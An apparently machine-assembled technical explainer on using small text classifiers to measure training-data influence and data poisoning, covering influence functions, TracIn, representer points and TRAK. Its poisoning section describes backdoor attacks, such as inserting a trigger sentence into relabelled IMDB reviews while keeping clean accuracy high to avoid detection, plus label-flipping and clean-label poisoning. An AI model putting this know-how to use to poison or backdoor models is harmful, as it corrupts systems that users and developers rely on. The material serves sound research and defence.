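# Small text classifiers as testbeds for measuring training-data influence and data poisoning

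## Background: small text classifiers, influence and poisoning

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a spam filter labels emails as spam or legitimate, and a sentiment model labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The classifier learns from training examples, which are texts that already have labels. Researchers who study influence measure how a model changes when they remove or alter particular training examples, while those who study data poisoning measure how much damage an attacker can do by deliberately adding or altering them.

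Much of this work uses small text classifiers. These range from a logistic regression on word counts, which a laptop can train in seconds, to a fine-tuned neural network with about 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be thousands of times larger, and nobody can retrain one from scratch for every document in its training data to measure that document's effect. Researchers can do this with a small enough classifier, so they can check an estimate of influence or a claim about poisoning against the results of retraining.

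### The models

The simplest small text classifiers ignore word order. They represent each text as a list of counts, one for each word in the vocabulary (a "bag of words"), then multiply each count by that word's weight and add up the products. A text with counts $x$ gets the score $s = \theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ holds the weights, and the sign of the score determines the label. Suppose a film-review model has a weight of 1.5 for "superb" and −1.2 for "dull". A review that contains "superb" once, "dull" twice and no other words with nonzero weights scores −0.9 and is labelled unfavourable.

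Training means finding the weights that minimise a loss, which measures how badly the model does on the labelled examples. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) use different losses. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, the loss on one text is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$ for logistic regression and $\max(0, 1-ys)$, the hinge loss, for the SVM. If the review above is unfavourable ($y=-1$), its logistic loss is about 0.34 and its hinge loss is 0.1. If the score fell below −1, the hinge loss would be zero and the review would no longer affect the weights, whereas under logistic regression every example has at least a small effect. Practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, called regularisation.

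A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, takes the words in order. It represents each word as a list of numbers (a word vector) and carries a running memory, the cell state $c_t$, from one word to the next:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $g_t$ is the new material, a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that the network computes from the current word's vector and its own output at the previous word. The network also recomputes the "gates" $f_t$ and $i_t$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, at every word. $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and $i_t$ sets how much of the new material to add. A "not" can therefore still affect how the network treats "funny" several words later, which is impossible in a model whose only input is a separate count for each word. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based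 text classification systems*, used this type of network with 100-number word vectors and a layer of 128 hidden units that runs over the text in both directions.

BERT is a network that Google released in 2018, already trained on a large body of general text. Researchers fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples of a single task. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, fine-tuned BERT-Base on 10,000 examples from film reviews, training only the last four of its twelve layers and an output layer. The resulting classifier labelled 89.6 per cent of 872 held-out sentences correctly.

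Unlike the LSTM and BERT, the linear models have a convex training loss, so any local minimum is also a global one, and with regularisation that minimum is a single point. Any competent optimiser therefore reaches the same weights wherever it starts. Training an LSTM or a BERT twice from different random seeds gives different parameters, and quite possibly different labels for a borderline text. The mathematics of influence is therefore straightforward for the linear models but less reliable for the LSTM and BERT, although all of them count as small.

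### The datasets

Three English text datasets recur in this research. The Enron spam data come from *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* (2006), for which Metsis and colleagues built six datasets by mixing the legitimate mail of particular Enron employees with fresh spam, keeping the messages in chronological order. The IMDB data, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, contain whole film reviews that are all "highly polar", so there are no lukewarm ones. SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains single sentences from film reviews, with each phrase rated by human judges.

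| Dataset | Training texts | Test texts | Word features | Test error of a linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 1,035 | 5,116 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 1,821 | – | – |

The Enron and IMDB rows follow *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), and the SST-2 row follows Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*. Counts vary a little between papers. For example, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives 4,147 training emails for what is otherwise the same Enron split. Researchers tend to report SST-2 accuracy on the separate validation set of 872 sentences because the download withholds the test labels.

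IMDB has more than three times as many word features as training reviews, so without regularisation many different settings of the weights could fit the training data equally well. SST-2 has more than five times as many training texts as the whole Treebank has sentences (11,855), so most of those texts must be phrases cut from longer sentences. Removing one text may well leave its near-duplicates in the training set, which should make the effect of any single removal small.

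### The leave-one-out effect

Koh and Liang put the basic question as a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change if a given training example had not been there? The direct way to answer is to take the example out, train again and compare. For a training example $z_i$ and a test text $z_{\text{test}}$, the leave-one-out effect is

$$\Delta(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}}; \theta_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}}; \theta)$$

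where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ holds the parameters after training on all $n$ examples, and $\theta_{-i}$ holds the parameters after training on the $n-1$ examples other than $z_i$. If the loss on a test review is 0.34 with the full training set and 0.36 without one particular training review, the leave-one-out effect of that review is 0.02. A positive value means that the example was helping with this test text, a negative one that it was doing harm.

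*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the leave-one-out effect to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who used it on linear models in 1982 under the name "case deletion diagnostics". Influence is a broader idea that also covers removing several examples at once, changing a label instead of deleting a text, or tracking a behaviour other than the loss. The leave-one-out effect is the usual standard for comparison because it is easy to understand and makes no assumption about the type of model. Most methods in use only estimate it. The best known, the influence function, estimates it from gradients and curvature without retraining.

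The definition assumes that training on the same data always gives the same model. This is true of a regularised linear model, up to the precision of the optimiser. For a neural network, the difference between $\theta_{-i}$ and $\theta$ also reflects a new random start and a new order of the data, which together can easily have a larger effect than the missing example. Researchers then have to average over many runs. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

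### Poisoning

Attacks on training data date back to at least 2006, when one targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed soon after. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies these attacks by the attacker's goal.

One aim of poisoning is to lower a model's overall accuracy until the model is useless. NIST calls this availability poisoning. Koh and colleagues call it an indiscriminate attack and define success as a higher average error on test data drawn from the same source as the clean training data. In an early example, Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter by sending it spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence. After training on these messages, the filter counted those words as evidence of spam and began sending legitimate mail to the spam folder.

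Another aim is to change the prediction on one chosen text, or a small group of texts, without changing the predictions on others. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a company that wants a spam filter to block everything a competitor sends.

The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a style. Dai and Chen used the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend". They inserted it at random places in unfavourable IMDB reviews, relabelled those reviews as favourable and added them to the training set. The attacker hopes that the trained model will then label any review with that sentence in it as favourable, however scathing the rest, and will handle all other reviews as before. Researchers judge the outcome by two figures:

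- Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs, not already of the target class, that the model gives the attacker's chosen output.
- Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger.

A backdoor attacker wants both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high. A fall in clean accuracy could expose the attack, just as routine monitoring reveals an attack on overall accuracy. Errors on triggered texts that have nothing to do with the trigger can inflate the attack success rate. The dose can be stated as the poison count (the number of poisoned examples) or the poison rate (their share of the training set). In a training set of 10,000 reviews, a poison rate of 1 per cent is a poison count of 100.

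Whatever the attack's aim, it matters whether the poisoned examples have false labels. Dai and Chen's do, since they are negative reviews labelled positive, which a person reading both the text and the label would notice. Label flipping, the simplest attack, only puts false labels on ordinary texts. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the texts but someone else labels them correctly. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software labels it. A clean-label backdoor for film reviews might add the trigger sentence only to reviews that really are positive, and rely on the model to associate the sentence with the positive label. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST, but they do not require the attacker to control the labels, and checking the labels will not reveal them. The stuffed spam is also clean-label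 poisoning, because a spammer's message is spam whatever words it contains.

### Why the two subjects share a testbed

An attacker choosing poison and an analyst scoring training examples both need to know how a change in the training data affects the model. Koh and Liang used influence functions for both purposes. They flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of the Enron training emails and used influence to decide which emails a human should check first. They also used it to work out how to alter training images so that the model would misclassify a chosen test image. They noted that this attack should extend to discrete data such as text, but did not try it. NIST describes an early defence for spam filters that adds each candidate email to the training set and rejects it if accuracy falls, in effect measuring the email's influence by retraining.

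Poisoning also gives researchers examples known to be responsible for a model's behaviour, which natural data does not. If a model classifies a harsh review as favourable because it contains a sentence about 3D films, the poisoned reviews caused the error, and an influence method that attributes it to other reviews has failed. However, the experimenter knows only that the poisoned examples are responsible *as a group*. Removing one of a hundred reviews that contain the trigger will probably leave the backdoor intact, so the leave-one-out effect of each may be close to zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Finding the poisoned examples and predicting the effect of removing one are therefore different tests, and a method could do well on one and badly on the other.

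The main reason to use small text classifiers for this work is that they are quick to retrain. Leave-one-out on $n$ examples requires $n+1$ trainings, one on the full set and one for each omitted example. With 10,000 examples, this takes about two hours and 47 minutes at one second per training, but nearly 417 days on a single GPU at one hour per training. If the model is a neural network and each of those hour-long trainings has to be repeated with fifty random seeds, the total rises to 57 years. Approximations that avoid retraining also take time at this scale. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one GPU to compute influence-function estimates for 10,000 training examples with respect to a single test text.

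Linear models also have a single optimum, so any change in the weights after removing training data is due to the removal, and researchers don't need to average over seeds. Scoring is easy because each output is one of two labels and is either right or wrong. The features are words, so a researcher who finds that an email has a large influence can read it and often see why. Experimenters can also plant something in the data, such as a flipped label or a trigger sentence, and know exactly where it is.

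An attack on a bag-of-words model only has to produce a list of word counts, which can be any non-negative whole numbers. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that such a list might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so an attack that works mathematically may not be possible to write as a real email.

### The question of transfer

Most people who study influence and poisoning today are concerned with large language models, which differ from a spam filter in ways that affect each of the advantages above. A language model generates long strings of text with no single correct value, so the researcher must decide what to measure before measuring influence. This could be the loss on a particular answer, the preference for one sentence over another, or the presence of some trait. The model is also pretrained on a vast corpus that no one has read, so the experimenter can still plant examples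 but cannot be sure what else in the corpus teaches the same thing. The dose is ambiguous too, because one per cent of 10,000 reviews is a hundred texts, while one per cent of a billion documents is ten million. An experiment at one size does not show whether an attacker at another size would need the same percentage or the same number of texts.

There is also no single optimum. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes how far language models are from meeting the conditions under which influence functions are exact. The theory requires a true minimum, but the loss surface is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. The paper adds that the leave-one-out effect is an unreliable target on such models, because it is very sensitive to randomness in retraining and can miss the combined effects of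 groups of examples. Some of these problems already arise with a fine-tuned BERT, which makes it a useful intermediate case. If a finding about logistic regression fails on BERT, there is little reason to expect it to hold for larger models.

Influence scores can be checked directly only on the smallest models. *LoRIF* (2026) includes a leave-one-out test on GPT-2 small, a language model of roughly BERT's size that OpenAI released in 2019. To measure the effect of 50 training examples, the researchers trained one full model and 50 reduced ones for each of 50 random seeds, a total of 2,550 runs. They used this many even though the full and reduced models for each seed shared a starting point and data order to reduce noise. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that, for larger models, the cost of retraining has led researchers to rely also on downstream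 tasks, such as testing whether the scores help select good training data. These tests are useful, but a score can identify useful data without correctly predicting what would happen if a given example were removed.

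## Theory: how influence scores are derived and computed

An influence function estimates a leave-one-out effect without retraining. It treats removing an example as a small change in that example's weight and calculates how far the minimum of the training loss moves. For a small convex model, this requires some calculus and a matrix inverse. Computing the inverse takes too much computation for larger models, so researchers either approximate it or use a score that does not need it.

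### Deriving the influence function

For a convex model, the trained parameters $\theta$ minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L(z_j;\theta)$$

where any penalty on large weights counts as part of the loss. Koh and Liang begin by giving one example, $z_i$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum then moves to

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_i;\theta)$$

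If $\epsilon = -1/n$, the extra term cancels the example's own share of the average, which has the same effect as removing it.

The gradient is zero at any minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_i;\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

When $\epsilon$ is small, $\theta_\epsilon$ lies close to $\theta$, and each term has a simple approximation. The gradient of $R$ was zero at $\theta$, so at $\theta_\epsilon$ it is roughly $H(\theta_\epsilon - \theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. The other term is roughly $\epsilon\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$, since any correction to it would be the product of two small quantities. Substituting both and solving gives

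$$\theta_\epsilon - \theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$$

The influence function for the parameters is the rate of change, $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$. The inverse exists because the loss of a strictly convex model curves upwards in every direction. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives the estimated effect of removal, $\theta_{-i} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$. By the chain rule, the loss on a test text changes by its own gradient times this shift in the parameters:

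$$\Delta(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}};\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$$

A positive value means the example was helping, as with the leave-one-out effect. Many papers give the formula with a minus sign and no $1/n$ because they describe adding weight to an example instead of removing the example.

Each training example can be pictured as a force pulling the weights towards values that would lower its own loss. At the minimum of the training loss, these forces cancel. Removing one example shifts the weights until the remaining forces balance. The Hessian corresponds to stiffness, so the weights move less in directions where the loss curves more sharply.

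The same derivation covers an altered example. Replacing $z_i$ with $z_i'$ is equivalent to removing one example and adding another, so the predicted shift is $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\left(\nabla L(z_i;\theta) - \nabla L(z_i';\theta)\right)$. The formula applies to changes such as a flipped label or a substituted word because the derivation relies on each example having a small weight, not on the two examples being similar.

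### The formula for logistic regression

For logistic regression, both the gradients and the Hessian are easy to write down. Let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the function that turns a score into a probability. The estimated leave-one-out effect becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\; y_{\text{test}}\,y_i\;\,\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}})\;\,\sigma(-y_i\theta^\top x_i)\;\,x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

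with $H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sigma(\theta^\top x_j)\,\sigma(-\theta^\top x_j)\,x_j x_j^\top$, plus $\lambda$ on the diagonal if there is a penalty on large weights.

The factor $\sigma(-y_i\theta^\top x_i)$ is the training error, which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label for the training text. A review that the model classifies correctly with 99 per cent confidence has a factor of 0.01 and hardly any influence, while a mislabelled review may have a factor close to 1. The corresponding factor for the test text is the same for every training example, so it affects the size of the scores but not their order.

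The last part, $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x_i$, measures the similarity between the two texts, adjusted by $H^{-1}$. Without $H^{-1}$, it would be the plain product $x_{\text{test}}^\top x_i$, which for word counts reflects how many words the texts share. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training data. If hundreds of other reviews contain the shared words, changing those words' weights would raise the loss on many of them, so removing one review has little effect.

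Koh and Liang tested whether the training error and the inverse Hessian matter by dropping each in turn from the influence formula, using a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the training error, the formula overestimated the influence of many training images. Without the inverse Hessian, it scored every training image with the same label as the test image as helpful and every other image as harmful, although many images with the same label were harmful. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative. Word counts are never negative either, so a score based only on shared words would make the same mistake in a spam filter.

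### A worked example

Suppose 100 film reviews each contain the word "great" once, and 80 of them are positive and 20 negative. The model has one weight, for "great", and no regularisation. The training loss is lowest when the predicted probability of a positive label matches the observed share, $\sigma(\theta) = 0.8$, which gives $\theta = \ln(80/20) = \ln 4 = 1.386$. The Hessian is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$.

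A negative review has a training error and a gradient of 0.8, so removing it should raise the weight by $0.8/(100 \times 0.16) = 0.050$. Retraining on the other 99 reviews gives a weight of $\ln(80/19)$, a true rise of $\ln(20/19) = 0.051$. Removing a positive review, whose training error is only 0.2, should lower the weight by about 0.0125, a quarter as much. Negative reviews have more influence because the model gives reviews containing "great" a high probability of being positive.

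A new positive review that contains "great" has a loss of $-\ln 0.8 = 0.223$ and a gradient of −0.2, so removing one negative training review should change the new review's loss by $-0.2 \times 0.050 = -0.010$. The true change is also −0.010. The change is negative because the removed review was making this prediction worse.

An attacker can raise this weight about a quarter more by relabelling a negative review as positive than by removing it. The predicted rise from relabelling is $(0.8 + 0.2)/16 = 0.0625$. The true rise, as the counts go from 80 positive and 20 negative reviews to 81 and 19, is 0.064.

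The approximation gets worse as more reviews go:

| Negative reviews removed | Predicted rise in the weight | True rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.0 | no limit |

The prediction multiplies the effect of one removal by the number removed. The true effect grows faster for two reasons. The Hessian used in the prediction still includes the removed reviews, although they no longer contribute to the loss. Each remaining review also contributes less curvature as the weight rises. With ten negative reviews removed, the predicted probability is 8/9, and the curvature per review has fallen from 0.16 to 0.099. With all twenty removed, every increase in the weight lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Regularisation would keep the true weight finite, but a prediction made at the old minimum could still fall far short of it.

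*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from the one-step Newton approximation, a standard tool for logistic regression. This approximation takes the removed example out of the Hessian, which raises the prediction for one review from 0.0500 to 0.0505. For ten reviews at once, it gives $8/14.4 = 0.56$, which is closer to 0.69 but still too low because it ignores the change in curvature.

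The approximation can be poor even with a large training set, because its accuracy depends on how much of the evidence about a weight is removed. If only ten reviews contained "great", eight positive and two negative, the weight would again be 1.386. Removing one negative review would have a predicted effect of 0.50 and a true effect of 0.69, however many reviews without the word were also in the training set. For rare words, regularisation has to provide most of the weight's resistance to change.

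The derivation also needs a loss with a useful second derivative, which the linear support vector machine lacks. Its hinge loss is made of two straight lines, so the second derivative doesn't indicate how close an example is to the bend. Koh and Liang found that influence functions then greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. They kept the hinge loss for training but calculated influence with a smooth approximation, $t\log(1+e^{(1-s)/t})$, where $s$ is the score times the label and $t$ is small. With $t = 0.001$, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

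### Inverse Hessians for larger models

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. The Enron spam filter has 5,116 word features, so its Hessian has 26 million entries, which a laptop can handle. IMDB's 89,527 features give a Hessian with 8 billion entries, which takes 64 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A BERT model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries, which takes 80 million gigabytes.

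The score requires only the product $s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}};\theta)$, a list of $p$ numbers, and not the inverse itself. Koh and Liang compute this product once for each test text, then score each training example by taking the dot product of its gradient with $s_{\text{test}}$. The slow step, computing $s_{\text{test}}$, therefore runs once per test text instead of once per pair of test and training texts.

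They find $s_{\text{test}}$ with Hessian-vector products. For any vector $v$, the product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Standard software can compute it in about the same time as an ordinary gradient, without forming $H$. Two common methods use these products to compute a product with the inverse of $H$.

The conjugate gradient method computes $H^{-1}v$ by finding the vector $t$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2}t^\top H t - v^\top t$, using only products of the form $Ht$. Reaching the exact answer may take $p$ steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. However, each step requires a pass through the whole training set.

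The alternative is a stochastic recursion known as LiSSA, which relies on the geometric series. For a number $h$ between 0 and 1, $1/h = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$, and a similar series gives $H^{-1}$ if all the curvatures lie in that range (if they do not, scaling the loss down fixes this). The calculation starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

$$r_j = v + (I - \tilde H)\,r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde H$ is the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example or a small batch. Each step is cheap because it uses so little data, and the random errors tend to average out.

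The series needs more terms when the loss is flatter. In the "great" example, where the curvature is 0.16, 27 terms come within 1 per cent of the answer. With a curvature of 0.001, the same accuracy would take about 4,600 terms. A neural network's loss is nearly flat in many directions, so the recursion can be slow. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite running times of several hours for a single test example.

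#### Damping

Each eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$ is the loss's curvature along one of the matrix's principal directions. Where a neural network's loss curves downwards, some eigenvalues are negative and the recursion can diverge. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive $\delta$ to every eigenvalue by replacing $H$ with $H + \delta I$.

Damping changes the inverse Hessian little in steep directions but a lot in flat ones. With $\delta = 0.01$, the predicted effect of removing one negative review in the "great" example falls from 0.050 to 0.047, but in a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the inverse curvature falls from 1,000 to 91. If $\delta$ is much larger than all the curvatures, $H + \delta I$ is almost a multiple of the identity matrix, and the score is roughly proportional to the dot product of two gradients. The choice of $\delta$ therefore affects which directions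 count as well as numerical stability. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that $\delta$ is hard to tune because there may be no true value to compare the scores with.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) avoid negative curvature by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, $G = \mathbb{E}[J^\top H_{\hat y} J]$. Here $J$ is the derivative of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, and $H_{\hat y}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. Using $G$ treats the outputs as linear in the parameters near their trained values. For the usual classification losses, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so damping makes it invertible. For logistic regression on word counts, $G$ equals the Hessian of the unpenalised loss because the outputs are exactly linear in the parameters.

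These changes alter what the score estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that on a network that has not converged, the damped score approximates the proximal Bregman response function rather than the result of retraining. This function describes the result of continuing from the trained parameters and adjusting the loss on one example, with penalties for moving the parameters or changing the predictions on the training data. An estimator can match it closely and still poorly predict the result of retraining from scratch.

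#### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the long recursion with a compact approximation to $G$. It first drops the entries for interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. A typical feed-forward layer in BERT-Base has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, or about 2.4 million parameters with biases, so its block alone has 5.6 trillion entries.

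The next step is to assume that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The block then factorises as $A \otimes S$, where $A$ holds the average products of pairs of inputs and $S$ holds the average products of pairs of output gradients. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. For the BERT layer, the two factors have about 10 million entries in total, and inverting their product only requires inverting each factor.

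The eigenvalue correction reduces the error caused by the independence assumption. It keeps the principal directions of $A \otimes S$ but uses the data to measure the curvature along each one. Damping then only adds $\delta$ to each measured value. The computationally intensive decompositions happen once, and every test text can reuse them. This let Grosse and colleagues compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

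*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines EK-FAC with the recursion in a method called ASTRA. ASTRA uses EK-FAC to rescale each step of the series, so that flat directions no longer take thousands of steps. It needs fewer iterations than the plain series and is more accurate than EK-FAC alone.

### Similarity and TracIn

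Two simpler scores omit the inverse Hessian. Gradient similarity scores a training example by $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}};\theta)^\top\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$, which is large when a change in the parameters that lowers the loss on one text would also lower it on the other. Feature similarity ignores the labels and compares the representations $\phi(x)$ that the model computes for the two texts, using $\phi(x_{\text{test}})^\top\phi(x_i)$. Both take one pass over the training data, but neither accounts for how the other training examples limit the effect of $z_i$ on the model.

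TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, applies gradient similarity throughout training. Stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters by taking a small step against the gradient of one example or a small batch. If step $t$ uses only $z_i$ and has learning rate $\eta_t$, the loss on the test text falls by approximately

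$$L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_t) - L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)$$

Adding this up over all the steps that used $z_i$ gives its share of the total fall in the test loss. Few people save the parameters after every step, so the practical version sums the product over a few saved checkpoints and scores every training example at each one. This requires computing one gradient per example per checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only some checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. But Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the checkpoint version gives identical examples identical scores, whereas the step-by-step version can give them very different scores depending on which batches they were in.

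TracIn and influence functions can give different results even on the "great" example. If TracIn uses two checkpoints with equal learning rates, one at the start of training, where $\theta = 0$, and one at the end, then for a positive test review each negative training review scores $-0.25 - 0.16 = -0.41$ and each positive one $0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$, up to a common factor. A negative review's score is thus 1.4 times the size of a positive one's, compared with four times under the influence function. At the start, the model has learned nothing, so every review moves the weight by the same amount. By the end, one more positive review makes little difference. TracIn includes the positive reviews' early effect, while the influence function measures only what would change if one of them were missing at the end. Influence-function scores for the whole training set add up to zero, because the gradients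 cancel at the minimum, and ideal TracIn scores add up to the whole fall in the test loss.

TracIn also ignores how later training modifies the effect of an early step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study a family of methods that include this. They estimate the effect of leaving $z_i$ out of step $t$ as

$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_s H_s)\right]\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)$$

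where $T$ is the final step and $H_s$ is the Hessian at step $s$. Each factor in the product shrinks the disturbance in directions where the loss curves upwards, as the other data pull the weights back. If the curvature and learning rate were constant and the example were missing from every step of a very long run, these shrinking contributions would form the same geometric series as LiSSA, and their sum would contain $H^{-1}$. Influence functions can therefore be seen as the limit of tracing the training process, for a model that has had time to settle.

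This formula and TracIn both assume plain stochastic gradient descent. Most neural networks are now trained with AdamW, an optimiser that carries momentum from step to step and rescales each parameter's updates. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. In one GPT-2 experiment, it raised the rank correlation between influence scores and measured effects from 0.37 to 0.73.

### Representer points

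Representer points start from the same condition as influence functions, that the gradient is zero at a minimum. For a linear model with the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, this condition rearranges to

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i x_i, \qquad a_i = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\,\ell'_i$$

where $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the model's output. The weights are therefore a sum of contributions from the training examples, and so is the score of any test text: $\theta^\top x_{\text{test}} = \sum_i a_i\,x_i^\top x_{\text{test}}$. Each term is one example's representer score. Without a penalty, $\lambda$ is zero and the formula breaks down, so the "great" example has no representer scores.

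For a neural network, the method applies this decomposition to the last layer and treats the rest of the network as fixed. It is very fast because it needs no gradients through the earlier layers. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) also describes it as more numerically stable than influence functions. However, the last layer must have a penalty and must have converged, which often requires extra training. The scores also don't measure the effect of removing an example, because they decompose the existing model's output and removal would change all the other $a_i$.

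Chih-Kuan Yeh, who proposed representer points with colleagues in 2018, later argued against relying on the last layer in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022). They observe that influence functions, representer points and TracIn can all be written as a similarity multiplied by terms for how sensitive the loss is to the model's output. The choice of layer determines the similarity. Nearly every training text uses the parameters in the last layer, so many texts get large scores of opposite sign that mostly cancel, which makes it hard to tell which texts matter.

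The effect was strongest for bias parameters, the constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. In a small news-topic classifier, only 102 of 21,222 parameters outside the word vectors were biases. They moved far less during training than the other weights (0.74 against 4.37), yet the total size of their gradients was slightly greater. Yeh and colleagues therefore drop the biases and apply TracIn to the word vectors, where two texts interact mainly through the words they share. Gradients for these vectors pass through all the later layers, so they still reflect each word's context.

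### Datamodels, the linear datamodeling score and TRAK

Datamodels use retraining instead of gradients. The researcher trains $m$ models on random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the data, records each model's output $f$ on a test text, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were present:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m\left(\beta^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(z_{\text{test}};\theta(S_j))\right)^2 + \mu\|\beta\|_1$$

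Here $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ is a list with a 1 for each example in the subset and a 0 for each one left out. The influence score of example $i$ is its coefficient $\beta_i$, and the penalty $\mu\|\beta\|_1$ drives most coefficients to zero. The method assumes that the examples' effects add up, but makes no assumption about convexity or the optimiser. *Datamodels* (2022) reports that the fitted regressions predicted the outputs of image classifiers trained on new subsets almost perfectly. However, according to Park and colleagues, accurate coefficients may require tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs.

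Park and colleagues turned the same idea into a test for any influence method. Let $\tau_i$ be the score that the method gives example $i$ for a test text $z$. Its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it, and the linear datamodeling score is

$$\text{LDS}(\tau, z) = \rho\left(\left\{f(z;\theta(S_j))\right\}_{j=1}^m,\;\left\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i\right\}_{j=1}^m\right)$$

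where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means that the method puts all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means no relationship. In their experiments, they used 100 random halves of the training set and averaged the outputs of five models for each half, to reduce the noise from random seeds.

Because the score uses only ranks, a method can score well while getting the size of effects wrong. In the "great" example, removing 1, 10 or 19 negative reviews has predicted effects of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 and true effects of 0.05, 0.69 and 3.0. The largest prediction is less than a third of the true value, but the rank correlation is 1. The test also removes half the data, so it doesn't measure how well a method predicts the effect of removing one example.

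TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues propose, aims to get similar results from far fewer trainings. It approximates a neural network by a logistic regression and then uses the one-step Newton formula. The procedure has five steps:

1. Treat the model's output as linear in its parameters near their trained values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of the output. For a classifier, the output is the log-odds of the correct label.
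2. Shorten each gradient from $p$ numbers to a much smaller number $k$ by multiplying it by a random matrix. This approximately preserves the products between gradients if $k$ is large enough.
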